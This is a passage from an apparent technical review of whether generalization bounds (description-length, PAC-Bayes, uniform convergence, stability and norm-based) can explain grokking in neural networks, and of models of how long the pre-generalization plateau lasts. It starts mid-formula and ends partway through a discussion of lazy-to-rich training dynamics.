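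gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A natural choice is P(h) = 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to describe h in a language fixed beforehand. With 95% confidence, the limit becomes

gap ≤ √[(b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n]

(The extra term 2 ln C in the version given earlier disappears if every description marks its own end.)

The proof covers all models at once, including any that the algorithm picks after looking at the data. It therefore covers every step of a training run, with a single 5% risk of failure for the whole run. The value of b can change from step to step, since the network at step 100,000 may have a much shorter description than the network at step 1,000.

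PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this idea. The learner returns a probability distribution Q over models instead of a single model h. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the prior distribution P, replaces ln(1/P(h)). If all the weight settings in a region work equally well, specifying the region takes fewer bits than specifying one setting exactly. Wilson notes that, contrary to a common belief, these bounds also apply to ordinary networks with a single setting of the weights.

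### A lookup table and a rule

Addition modulo 97 has a table of 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Suppose a network trains on half of them, or 4,704. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes about 6.6 bits to store, so a lookup table with all the training answers takes about 31,000 bits. A rule for adding two numbers and taking the remainder is far shorter, say 1,000 bits, which is enough for 125 characters of code.

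| What the description contains | Bits | Limit on error over the whole table | Same limit for unseen entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training answers and a list of which entries they belong to | 40,400 | 1.73 | 3.45 |
| The training answers alone | 31,000 | 1.51 | 3.02 |
| A rule (assumed length) | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| A more compact rule (assumed length) | 200 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The last column is there because the theorem and the experiments measure different things. The theorem limits the error on fresh draws from the same source, which here means the whole table, training entries included. Experimenters plot accuracy on the unseen half. If the network makes no mistakes on the training half, its error on the unseen half is twice its error over the whole table, and the limit doubles too. (The proof assumes independent draws, while experimenters draw entries without repeats, but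 Hoeffding's inequality holds in that case as well.)

The bound clearly separates memorizing from knowing the rule. For a lookup table, it excludes no error rate, while a network described by a 1,000-bit rule must, with 95% confidence, be right on at least 46% of the unseen entries, compared with about 1% for guessing. Even with two possible answers instead of 97, the bound doesn't show that a lookup table beats guessing. Storing each label then takes one bit, which limits the error rate to about 0.59, while guessing has an error rate of 0.5.

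For models that make no training mistakes, a sharper version of the bound replaces the square root with (b ln 2 + ln 20)/n. It lowers the limit for the 1,000-bit rule from 0.27 to 0.15, but the limit for the lookup table is 4.6, which is still above 1.

One can also use the bound to find a minimum description length for networks on the plateau. Such a network is wrong on about 99% of unseen entries, which is about 49.5% of the whole table. Putting that gap into the square-root formula and solving for b gives about 3,300 bits. So, with 95% confidence, no network on the plateau has a description shorter than that in the chosen language. If training brings the description below 3,300 bits, the error on unseen entries must by then have left the 99% level. This constrains the order of events, but converting the limit from bits to training steps would require knowing how quickly training shortens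 the description. The jump may also come well before the description reaches 3,300 bits, since a network can generalize while its shortest known description is still long.

The formula gives a useful limit only if somebody finds a short description of the network, in a language chosen before seeing the training data. A network with 400,000 weights stored at 32 bits each takes 12.8 million bits, for which the formula gives a limit of about 31. A language built around the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their network would probably give very short descriptions of networks that have learned modular addition. They found those waves by studying a finished network, so the language could support a valid bound for later runs on fresh random training sets, but not for the run they studied.

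All of this follows because no valid generalization bound, whatever its complexity term, can be lower than the true error. During the plateau, the training error is near zero and the error on unseen entries is near 0.99, so a valid bound has to stay at about 0.99 or higher until the jump begins. Any earlier warning can come only from changes in the bound within the range where it excludes nothing. For instance, if a norm-based bound fell from 40 to 4 during the plateau, it would be reasonable to suspect that something useful is happening in the network. That suspicion would rest on the observed trend, because a bound of 4 implies no more about test error than a bound of 40.

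### The earlier dispute over large networks

Before grokking was discovered, researchers had much the same argument about the size of networks. According to Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2017) drew wide attention to the finding that image-recognition networks can fit completely random labels, although the same networks generalize well when trained on the real ones. They presented this as contradicting what theorists thought they knew, since VC dimension and Rademacher complexity treat the two cases alike. In a 2021 version of the paper, they proposed that a measure of complexity cannot be a good measure of generalization if it comes out the same on real and random labels. VC dimension fails this test. It also fails a stricter version that grokking makes possible, in which the labels are the same before and after the jump and only the weights differ.

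Belkin and colleagues (2019) described what they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error first falls and then rises as the model approaches the interpolation threshold, the point at which it can just fit all its training data. Textbooks described only this part of the curve, but with still more parameters, the test error often falls again. Wilson points out that physicists had described such curves by 1989, and that Belkin and colleagues also produced them with methods other than neural networks.

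Oneto and colleagues replied in 2022 that critics had used the wrong part of the theory. Their first experiment fits polynomials of increasing size to eight points from a simple zigzag curve. The Rademacher complexity keeps rising with the number of parameters, so a bound based on it favors a small model with p = 2. Hypothesis stability worsens near the interpolation threshold and then improves, so a bound based on it favors p = 16, where the test error is also low. A second experiment, with 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a layer of fixed random features, gave similar results. Their longer 2023 article extended the argument to deep learning.

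The theoretical part of the 2022 argument is that if a model generalizes better beyond the threshold, it must be learning more and memorizing less, so its stability must improve. This does not explain why the model would generalize better in the first place. Beyond the threshold the training error is practically zero, so by definition H is practically equal to the expected test error, and their plots should agree. The experiments do show that practitioners can estimate H from the training data and use it to choose the size of a model. In this respect H resembles cross-validation, in which one repeatedly holds back part of the data to check the model.

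Wilson's argument is more substantial, because description length and test error are not the same thing by definition. He starts from what he calls soft inductive biases, which let a model represent almost anything but make it prefer simple solutions. His main example is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It returns a straight line when the data points lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. So a simple model that nobody considers mysterious does what Zhang and colleagues found surprising, and we can't predict its behavior by counting its parameters.

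Wilson cites a bound that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) computed for a neural network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With at least 95% confidence, the network's error rate was at most 16.6%, while guessing would give 90%. Dziugaite and Roy's (2017) PAC-Bayes bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on real labels of handwritten digits but vacuous for networks trained on noisy labels, so it passes the test of Zhang and colleagues.

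He explains the second descent by compression. Once a model has enough parameters to fit the data in many ways, adding more makes simple solutions easier to find. One measure of this is the effective dimensionality

N = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α)

where the λ_i describe how sharply the training loss curves in different directions around the solution, and α is a constant. Directions that curve much more than α count as nearly one parameter each, and flat directions count as nearly zero. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 add up to about 1.9 effective parameters. In the experiments that Wilson reports, this number rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls together with the test error.

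Wilson discusses grokking in only two brief passages. In one he sets it aside, and in the other he mentions that researchers have found it in linear models, which fits his view that such behavior isn't special to deep learning. He never computes a bound over a grokking run. One of his other arguments is hard to reconcile with grokking. He argues that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more room than those that generalize badly, so an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to end up with a bad one. But on modular arithmetic, ordinary gradient descent finds a bad one first and can stay with it for tens of thousands of steps. Either bad solutions are not so rare on this task, or training reaches them sooner despite their rarity. Wilson's bounds cannot be used to tell which is true, because they apply to whatever solution training has reached.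 His claim may well hold for the more typical uses of deep learning he is writing about.

### When the bound must cover too many training sets

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) make the most detailed case against bounds of this general type in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They first checked norm-based bounds on five-layer networks trained on different numbers of handwritten digits. With m training examples, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but two published bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved farther from their starting values as the training set grew. With ten times as much data, the error dropped to 37% of its former level and the bounds became at least about 4.8 times as large. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

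Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the cause in uniform convergence, the proof method behind VC, Rademacher and norm-based bounds. A uniform convergence bound must hold for a whole set of models at once, on all but a small fraction of training sets. Removing models that the algorithm would never produce can tighten the bound. They removed all such models, and in their example the remaining ones all had tiny test error, but the bound was still nearly vacuous.

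The example is a linear classifier. Every input has a short signal part, which reveals the label, and a very long part that is pure noise. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. On any input, the signal part then contributes 4 points toward the correct label. On a training input, the noise part contributes about 32 more, because the classifier has stored that noise in its weights. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing, so the signal part determines the prediction, which is nearly always right.

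If the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every input wrong, because the stored noise now contributes about −32 on each one and outweighs the signal. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original, and a uniform convergence bound can't exclude it as improbable. The bound must therefore cover a classifier whose true error is almost 0 but whose error on an ordinary dataset is 1, which puts its limit on the gap between the two errors close to 1.

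Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error was small and fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

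In these settings, the result rules out every two-sided uniform convergence bound, meaning one that limits the gap in both directions, however one chooses the set of models. By their account, it also rules out PAC-Bayes bounds there. It does not rule out a purely one-sided bound, although they know of no easy way to get one. Nor does it rule out stability bounds, which use a different method that they recommend exploring. Bounds for a modified network also remain possible. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound doesn't explain why the original classifier works. They also state that uniform convergence may still succeed if training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

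That last exception matters for grokking because many of the standard experiments use weight decay. In Nanda and colleagues' run, weight decay removed the memorized solution and left the general one, which resembles deleting the stored noise by hand. But in Nagarajan and Kolter's example the stored noise does no harm on new data, whereas on the plateau the memorized solution still makes nearly every answer on new data wrong. Their theorem concerns models that already generalize even though the bound is vacuous. Before the jump, the model does not yet generalize, so a vacuous bound is appropriate.

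Their result also doesn't refute Wilson, because it proves that uniform convergence can fail for particular tasks and models, and the good bounds Wilson cites are for different ones. Many of the early good bounds were for compressed networks, which fall under the exception for modified networks. Wilson answers that the compressed versions often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that more recent bounds for language models don't use this kind of compression.

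### When the bound must suit every task

A bound could be valid in every case but informative in only some. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it comes close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They ask whether a bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting. They call a setting overparameterized if the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn all the tasks under consideration, so their definition doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

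A generalization bound computed only from the training data, the learned function and the class of possible functions cannot explain a sudden change in performance. Suppose the learned function fits all the training examples. It may be the true rule, or it may be one of many functions that agree with the true rule on those examples and are arbitrary elsewhere. The bound is computed from the same information in both cases, so its value is the same, although the true error is zero in the first case and large in the second. If the class has VC dimension d and there are n training examples, with n at most d/2, every such estimate is off by at least about (d − n)/4d, which is one eighth at n = d/2, in roughly half of the cases either among algorithms that return the true rule or among those that return an arbitrary function that fits.

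Gastpar and colleagues put VC, Rademacher and norm-based bounds in this category when people apply them to large networks, along with some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. They acknowledge that others may classify them differently. Wilson's description-length bound also fits, since it needs only the training error and the description of the learned function. He acknowledges that the bound becomes loose when the chosen language doesn't suit the model. In the modulo-97 example, the limit of 0.27 depends on a language in which modular addition has a short description. If the correct answers had been random numbers, a language chosen in advance would probably not have helped.

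Bounds can also use full knowledge of the learning algorithm, as stability bounds do. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some suitable part of a rich class of tasks well, no such bound for that algorithm can be tight across the whole class. The algorithm may perform well, but nobody can be sure of this from the training data. Their example is linear functions modulo a prime q. When q = 11, any estimate of the error for the algorithms they consider is off by about 0.45 or more in at least 40% of cases, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

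The theorem does not cover the standard grokking task, although the two look similar, because the theorem requires fewer training examples than input coordinates. Addition modulo 97 is a linear function of two coordinates, so the theorem would apply only to a training set with a single example, and the experiments use thousands. Neither impossibility result prevents a bound from changing during one run on one task, because the learned function changes at the jump. The results still allow bounds for a specific combination of algorithm and data source, and Gastpar and colleagues suggest that theorists work on these. They add that measuring the error on held-out data always works but offers little insight into why an algorithm generalizes.

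## Do stability and norm bounds explain grokking?

Oneto and colleagues' 2025 conference paper uses only hypothesis stability and two experiments. Their 2026 journal article adds norm-based bounds and two more experiments.

### The argument from stability

In the conference paper, Oneto and colleagues start from the rule of thumb that the complexity term grows in proportion to the number of gradient steps, which makes grokking look like a counterexample.

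Their answer is to measure the term instead of approximating it. In their version of hypothesis stability, one leaves out a training example z, retrains for the same number of steps, and compares the two networks' losses on a fresh example z′. The average difference is

β = E |loss of A(D) on z′ − loss of A(D without z) on z′|

where A(D) is again the model trained on D. The complexity term is proportional to β, and no theorem requires β to grow with the number of steps. If β falls during a particular run, longer training improves the bound for that run, and a late rise in test accuracy is no anomaly. Grokking would then conflict with the rule of thumb about training steps but not with the theory behind it.

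This is a good reply to the charge that grokking contradicts the theory, but it does less to explain grokking, partly because of how this version of stability works. The bound that contains β uses the leave-one-out error rather than the training error. The leave-one-out error is found by repeatedly training without one example and testing on that example. On the plateau in modular arithmetic, a network gets about 99% of unseen entries wrong, so its leave-one-out error is also about 99%. If we count wrong answers, β is the chance that exactly one of the two networks is right, which is at most about 2% when each is right 1% of the time.

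So by this measure the network is already almost perfectly stable on the plateau. Stability may get worse during the jump, because leaving out an example can slightly change when the jump happens, and for a while one network will have generalized and the other won't. The improvement has to show up in the leave-one-out error, a form of cross-validation. With a continuous loss, β can behave differently, since two networks can be wrong with very different confidence. The replace-one version of stability does track the jump, but only because after memorization it equals the expected test loss.

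### Four experiments

The first experiment in the journal article uses a linear classifier with two weights. The training points lie in a plane, and many straight lines separate the two classes. The maximum-margin line is the one farthest from the nearest points on both sides. Oneto and colleagues computed this line, placed test points close to it, and removed the central ones. Test accuracy could then improve only once the classifier's line had turned to nearly the same angle as the maximum-margin line.

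This model is small enough to retrain many times, so β was estimated directly, once by counting wrong answers and once with the training loss. β kept falling after the training curve had flattened, and the test error fell too. But the norm of the weights rose, which would suggest the classifier was getting worse.

The norm rises because the training loss, exp(−y f(x)), never reaches zero. Once the line separates the classes, gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the weights larger. Doubling both weights doubles the norm without changing any prediction. Oneto and colleagues attribute the failure to norm-based bounds being loose. But classical margin bounds divide the norm by the margin, the smallest value of y f(x) on the training data. Doubling the weights also doubles the margin, so the ratio depends only on the angle of the line, and it is smallest for the maximum-margin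 line. A margin bound would therefore have changed in the right direction here, but the formula in the article omits the margin.

More seriously, the test points don't come from the same distribution as the training points. The experiment places them where a small error in the classifier's angle raises the test error most. Generalization bounds don't cover such a shift, and the classifier may have done well all along on data from the training distribution. So the bound doesn't apply to the test error in the only experiment that measured stability directly.

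Retraining the three deep networks with single examples left out would have taken too much computation, so Oneto and colleagues used a proxy for stability, the condition number, calculated from each network's internal representation. They also calculated a product of weight norms adapted to each architecture. For the fully connected network, which classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, they multiplied the norms of all the layers. The graph network predicts a numerical property of small molecules from the QM9 dataset. For its convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters in many places, they used only the norm of the largest filter. The transformer was trained on Power and colleagues' task, arithmetic modulo 97. Each block's factor in the product is the largest norm among its attention matrices, multiplied by the norms of its two other matrices.

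| Model and data | Source of the stability figure | Stability over training | Weight norm over training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, toy points | Direct estimate | Improves | Rises |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Condition number | Improves | Falls |
| Graph network, QM9 | Condition number | Improves | Falls |
| Transformer, arithmetic modulo 97 | Condition number | Improves | Falls |

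Oneto and colleagues interpret the falling curves as progress that the usual error measures do not show. But in the MNIST and QM9 runs, part of the fall in the norm comes from the setup. Both runs repeat experiments in which Liu and colleagues produced grokking by starting from unusually large weights, three times the normal scale for QM9. Weight decay shrinks such weights whether or not the network generalizes.

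### How the claim changed

The conference paper concludes that existing theories suffice and that stability can reveal "early signs of grokking". In the more cautious journal article, Oneto and colleagues drop the rule of thumb about training steps and present the experiments as evidence that their analysis "sometimes provides valuable insights" and "at other times fails". They also concede that no theory yet links norm bounds to grokking or describes how either kind of bound changes over training.

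The article's discussion calls increased stability "a key driver of generalization", and its conclusion suggests that people might be able to anticipate or influence the onset of grokking. But Oneto and colleagues only observed how stability and generalization developed together. To show that stability drives generalization, they would have to change stability and see whether the jump in generalization happens earlier or later.

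The curves don't show when the jump should happen either. Suppose the product of norms falls from 1,000 to 10 over a run. Nothing in the theory implies that test accuracy should rise when the product reaches 100 rather than 20. We could at least compare a complete bound with an error rate, but Oneto and colleagues drop the constants and plot quantities that are only proportional to the complexity term. They justify this by pointing out that the data and architecture stay fixed during a run. This is reasonable for constant factors, but the margin changes during training.

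Their papers also don't describe any run that failed to grok. Any quantity that falls steadily during training will accompany a late improvement, even one as irrelevant as the number of steps left. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on the formula x³ + xy² + y. If the condition number and the norm also fall in such a run, their fall isn't a sign that generalization is coming.

### What the condition number measures

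A network's representation of an input is the list of d numbers that it passes on to its final, task-specific part. For n training examples, these lists form a matrix R with n rows and d columns. Oneto and colleagues calculate

K = R Rᵀ

an n × n matrix that records how similar the representations of each pair of examples are. Its condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions.)

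The idea comes from linear regression. Fitting the labels exactly requires solving a system of equations, which involves dividing by the singular values of K. If the smallest is 0.001, a change of 0.001 in the labels can change a coefficient of the solution by 1. Removing a single example may then change the fitted function a lot.

The journal article states that β is proportional to the condition number and cites three works on bounds of this kind. One of them, by Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), is *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*. It concerns regression with fixed features and squared loss, in which the algorithm picks the smallest solution that fits the data exactly. For that case, Rangamani and colleagues prove that leaving out an example raises the loss on it, on average, by at most C₁β₁ + C₂β₂, where C₁ and C₂ are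 constants and

β₁ = E[ ‖K^½‖ · ‖K†‖ · cond(K) · ‖y‖ ]

β₂ = E[ ‖K^½‖ · ‖K†‖ · cond(K)² · ‖y‖² ]

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix or the length of a vector, K† is the (generalized) inverse of K, and y is the list of training labels.

This is only an upper bound, so true stability could improve while the bound gets worse. Factors other than the condition number also change during training. If weight decay halves every number in the representation, the condition number stays the same but ‖K^½‖ · ‖K†‖ doubles, and so does the bound. The labels affect the bound only through their overall size, so for a given representation, correct labels and random labels of equal size give the same bound. The theorem also assumes fixed features, while a transformer changes its features throughout training and usually uses a different loss function from the theorem's.

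Another problem is that K's condition number is infinite when n is larger than d. K has at most d nonzero singular values, so at least n − d are zero. Rangamani and colleagues avoid this for linear features by assuming that n is at most d.

Power and colleagues' division run has 4,656 training examples, so the representation would need at least 4,656 numbers per example. Oneto and colleagues don't report d, but networks for these tasks are usually much narrower. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used transformers of width 128 on a very similar task, with at least 2,554 training examples. For such a network, K would have at least 2,426 zero singular values. On a computer, rounding turns these zeros into tiny numbers, so the condition number becomes huge and depends mostly on rounding errors.

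Oneto and colleagues may have used a batch of fewer than d examples, or ignored the zeros, though neither paper mentions such a step. If they ignored the zeros, the proxy measures how evenly the representation uses its d directions. An improvement in this during grokking would be surprising, because DeMoss and colleagues found that the weight matrices of generalizing networks come to rely on fewer directions, and a representation concentrated in a few directions has a large condition number. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one concerns weights and the other representations. But without knowing how Oneto and colleagues handled the zeros, the falling curve for the transformer is hard to interpret.

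### Evidence for and against the weight norm

Researchers had proposed weight size as an explanation for grokking before Oneto and colleagues studied it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) summarizes this earlier work. Liu and colleagues showed experimentally that larger starting weights and weaker weight decay delay generalization, and Lyu and colleagues later proved this for a class of models. Several groups also found that the Euclidean norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) generally falls as a network goes from memorizing to generalizing. On this account, training first reaches a solution near the large starting weights, and weight decay then slowly moves the weights toward a solution with a smaller norm that generalizes.

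A simulation by Rangamani and colleagues seems to support the preference for small weights. They generated 200 examples from a linear rule with 1,000 coefficients, so infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly. Starting from the smallest solution, they added larger and larger vectors that didn't change its predictions on the training examples. The training error stayed at zero while the test error rose, and the smallest solution did best.

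However, even the best of these solutions, the smallest one, predicts new data poorly. With random inputs, 200 examples span only a fifth of the input dimensions, so this solution recovers on average a fifth of the rule's squared size. Its squared error on new data is about 80% of the error from always predicting zero.

Notsawo and colleagues use this weakness to build a counterexample. Their task is to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of which are nonzero, from 30 measurements. When they added a small penalty on the sum of the estimates' absolute values, which favors solutions with many zeros, the model grokked. Its training error soon fell to about one millionth, but it recovered the unknown numbers much later.

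Notsawo and colleagues then replaced this penalty with ordinary weight decay and started from large weights. The Euclidean norm fell and the error on new data then changed abruptly, but the model never found the right answer. It converged to the smallest solution that fits the measurements, which spreads its weight over many coordinates instead of five. They call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work. It is close to the control run missing from Oneto and colleagues' papers, because the norm falls but the model doesn't generalize.

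They also found the reverse case, in which a network generalized while its Euclidean norm rose. This happened when they trained a small network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The network also grokked with ordinary weight decay and with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favors matrices that use few directions. Weaker penalties made the delay before generalization longer.

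So a falling Euclidean norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for grokking. Notsawo and colleagues also found that deeper linear networks can recover sparse solutions without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent on such networks already favors sparse solutions. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) notes that neural networks can grok without explicit regularization, and one of Power and colleagues' best-known runs grokked without it.

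These results count against the Euclidean norm as a general explanation, but they don't refute all norm-based bounds. For linear models, Oneto and colleagues give a formula that can use whichever norm the training method penalizes, and classical theory includes bounds based on absolute weights, which would single out the right solution in the sparse example. But somebody has to choose the norm. The Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute weights can both fall during training, though only the second leads to the right answer here. A researcher who didn't know that only five numbers were nonzero would have no reason to plot one rather than the other.

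### Description length during a grokking run

A network is simpler to describe when its weights are small, many of them are zero, or its weight matrices have low rank. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* uses this kind of simplicity to propose a mechanism for grokking. If training can easily reach a complex solution that fits the data, but not a simple one, the model finds the complex one first and moves to the simple one later. The mechanism assumes that simpler solutions generalize better, which the paper describes as justified for algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic.

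DeMoss and colleagues tested an idea of this kind by estimating how many bits it takes to describe a network as it trains. They simplified each network before compressing it, because most of the raw weight file is random detail left over from the starting weights and from training, and its compressed size hardly changes over a run. To simplify a network, they rounded its weights and replaced its matrices with ones that use fewer directions. Among the simplifications that changed the training loss by less than a set tolerance, they searched for the one that gave the smallest file after ordinary compression. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from compressing the raw weights.

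They applied this method to transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The training set was 20% of the table for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. In the regularized networks, the description grew while the network memorized its examples, then shrank as the network generalized. The networks without regularization stayed complex and never generalized. The rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances.

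This is better evidence than the curves in Oneto and colleagues' papers, because it includes networks that didn't grok. But the two groups differ in regularization, which itself pushes a network toward shorter descriptions. For some networks, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights and penalized the number of directions that each matrix uses, and their compression method takes advantage of the features this produces. So regularization could have shortened the description and improved test accuracy separately. Training a regularized network on random answers would help separate these effects, since there would be no rule to learn.

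The result also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the descriptions were about twice as long, and the rise and fall was no longer visible in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes another measure, the Linear Mapping Number, which extends counting the regions in which a network behaves linearly. According to that paper, it too tracks grokking on modular arithmetic where the Euclidean norm can't.

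DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. They don't derive when grokking will happen, and they describe a theory that could predict such dynamics as a goal for future work. They connect their complexity measure to a description-length bound with every term specified, but the bound doesn't rule out any outcome for any of their networks at any point in training.

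With 2,554 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate drops below 1 only if the description of the network is shorter than about 7,300 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The attention and feedforward layers of DeMoss and colleagues' one-layer transformer contain about 197,000 weights, or 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each, so the description would have to be more than 800 times shorter than the uncompressed weights. DeMoss and colleagues attribute the gap to the large number of parameters and the small dataset. Throughout the rise and fall in description length, the bound therefore allows a network that gets every answer wrong.

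## What determines how long the plateau before a jump lasts?

Generalization bounds don't predict when a network's performance will jump, so a theory of the plateau's length has to describe how the weights change during training. Several theories do this. In most of them, a fast process fits the training data, and then a slow process finds a solution that also works on new data. They differ on what makes the second process slow, and therefore on what would shorten the plateau.

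### A weak feature that has to grow

Gning and Dohmatob's model, with its one weak but reliable feature among many noise features, is simple enough to solve by hand. Each label y is +1 or −1, the useful feature is εy, and there are d noise features of typical size 1. The model predicts

f = uv(εy) + w·z

where z is the list of noise features, and u, v and the list w are adjustable weights. The useful feature passes through two weights, much as a signal passes through two layers of a network. Its total contribution is c·y, where c = εuv, so the model is perfect when c is 1 and w is zero.

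Suppose there are n training examples, and gradient descent reduces the squared error in very small steps, without weight decay and with u and v starting out equal. In a finite sample, each noise feature correlates with the labels a little by accident. Let a be the list of these accidental correlations, and let B be the matrix of correlations among the noise features themselves. The weights then follow two equations:

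dw/dt = (1 − c)a − Bw

dc/dt = 2εc(1 − c − a·w)

The second equation has ε and c as factors. Both are tiny at the start, so c barely changes at first. The factor c appears because the gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so small weights get small gradients. The noise weights are not slowed in this way. While c is still tiny, they settle where the right-hand side of their equation is zero, at w = (1 − c)B⁻¹a, which is the ordinary least-squares fit of the labels to the noise.

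If there are fewer noise features than examples, this fit accounts for a share of about d/n of the variation in the labels, even though the noise is irrelevant. Only the remaining share, q = 1 − d/n, is left to drive c:

dc/dt = 2εq·c(1 − c)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of room. If we measure time in units of 1/(2εq), the time needed to get from a starting value c₀ to c is

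ln[c(1 − c₀) / (c₀(1 − c))]

From a start of 0.001, the coefficient takes about 4.7 units to reach 0.1 and 9.1 units to reach 0.9.

Test accuracy depends on how large c is compared with the noise weights. For 400 examples and 360 noise features, the formulas give these values:

| Slow time | Useful coefficient c | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 4.7 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 6.9 | 0.5 | 63% |
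| 8.5 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 9.1 | 0.9 | 99.9% |

With ε = 0.01, one unit of slow time is about 1,000 steps of gradient descent at Gning and Dohmatob's step size of 0.5. Meanwhile, training accuracy approaches 99.9% through the noise alone.

The useful coefficient c follows the same equation before, during and after the jump in this model, but it has little effect on test accuracy until it is large enough relative to the noise. Accuracy rises by only about one percentage point in the first 4.7 units of time, which is more than half the time it takes to reach 95%. If c started at a millionth instead of a thousandth, the plateau would last 6.9 units longer, but the rise from 55% to 95% would still take about 2.6 units. A smaller starting value, c₀, therefore makes the jump look more sudden relative to the whole run. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations, the delay did grow linearly with ln(1/c₀).

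In this model, training accuracy also hides progress during the plateau that is visible in the training loss. The fit to the noise leaves a tenth of the variation in the labels unexplained, and this remaining error makes c grow. By the time c reaches 0.1, the training loss has fallen by another 19%, though test accuracy is still 51%. If there are more noise features than examples, the model can use the noise to fit every label exactly. No error is then left to make c grow, so the model stays at chance.

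### Early, late or never

Gning and Dohmatob's formulas also give the condition for each of the three outcomes. The model generalizes early if the fast phase is enough to reach the target accuracy, which requires the useful coefficient c to start fairly large. If c starts small, accuracy barely passes 50% in the fast phase. The model groks if c later grows beyond the level that the target requires, which is 0.83 for 95% accuracy in the example above, and fails if c stops short of that level.

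Weight decay can stop it short. With a weight decay of λ, c no longer approaches 1 but 1 − β, where

β = λ/(εq)

A weak feature needs large values of u and v to make c = εuv equal to 1, and weight decay penalizes large values. In the example, β must stay below 0.17 to reach 95%. In the earlier failed run, with λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, β is 1, so c shrinks toward zero. If the feature is ten times as strong and weight decay stays the same, β is 0.1 and the model generalizes.

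Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking here either, since the equations for c and w above don't include it. Adding weight decay slows this model down, even when the amount is small enough that the model still reaches high accuracy. With a weight decay of β = 0.1, the time to 95% accuracy rises from 8.5 to 10.3 units.

Slightly less data can make the plateau much longer. With 360 noise features, going from 400 to 380 examples cuts q from 0.1 to 0.053, which nearly doubles the unit of slow time. Power and colleagues similarly found that a slightly smaller training set greatly lengthened the delay on permutations. As the number of noise features approaches the number of examples, the noise weights also grow, so c must get closer to 1 to outweigh them. With 395 noise features and 400 examples, the unit of time is eight times as long as with 360 noise features, and c must reach 0.94 for 95%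 accuracy.

Gning and Dohmatob derive exact delays because they give the model the useful feature as one of its inputs. A network that learns modular addition has to build its useful feature from the symbols. Gning and Dohmatob say the next step for their theory is to address how a network discovers such a feature.

### When the features themselves change

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to this building of features. Their account starts from an approximation that holds as long as training has changed the weights only a little:

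f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the random starting weights. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features, the gradients ∇f(w₀, x), stay fixed during training. Its predictions depend only on a measure of similarity between inputs called a kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′). In this kernel regime, a network can fit its training data without changing its internal features. Kumar and colleagues propose that the memorized solution in grokking is roughly this kernel solution, and that test performance improves once the network leaves the kernel regime and begins to learn features.

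The paper's main example has inputs with D coordinates and a target equal to half the square of one weighted sum of those coordinates. The starting features favor linear functions, so a network confined to them needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. If D is 100, that means tens of thousands of examples versus hundreds, up to constant factors. With a training set between these two sizes, a network in the kernel regime fits its training data but does badly on new inputs. In the experiments, test error rose at first because the network was fitting the squared target with a linear function. It fell when the weights began to line up with the direction that determines the target.

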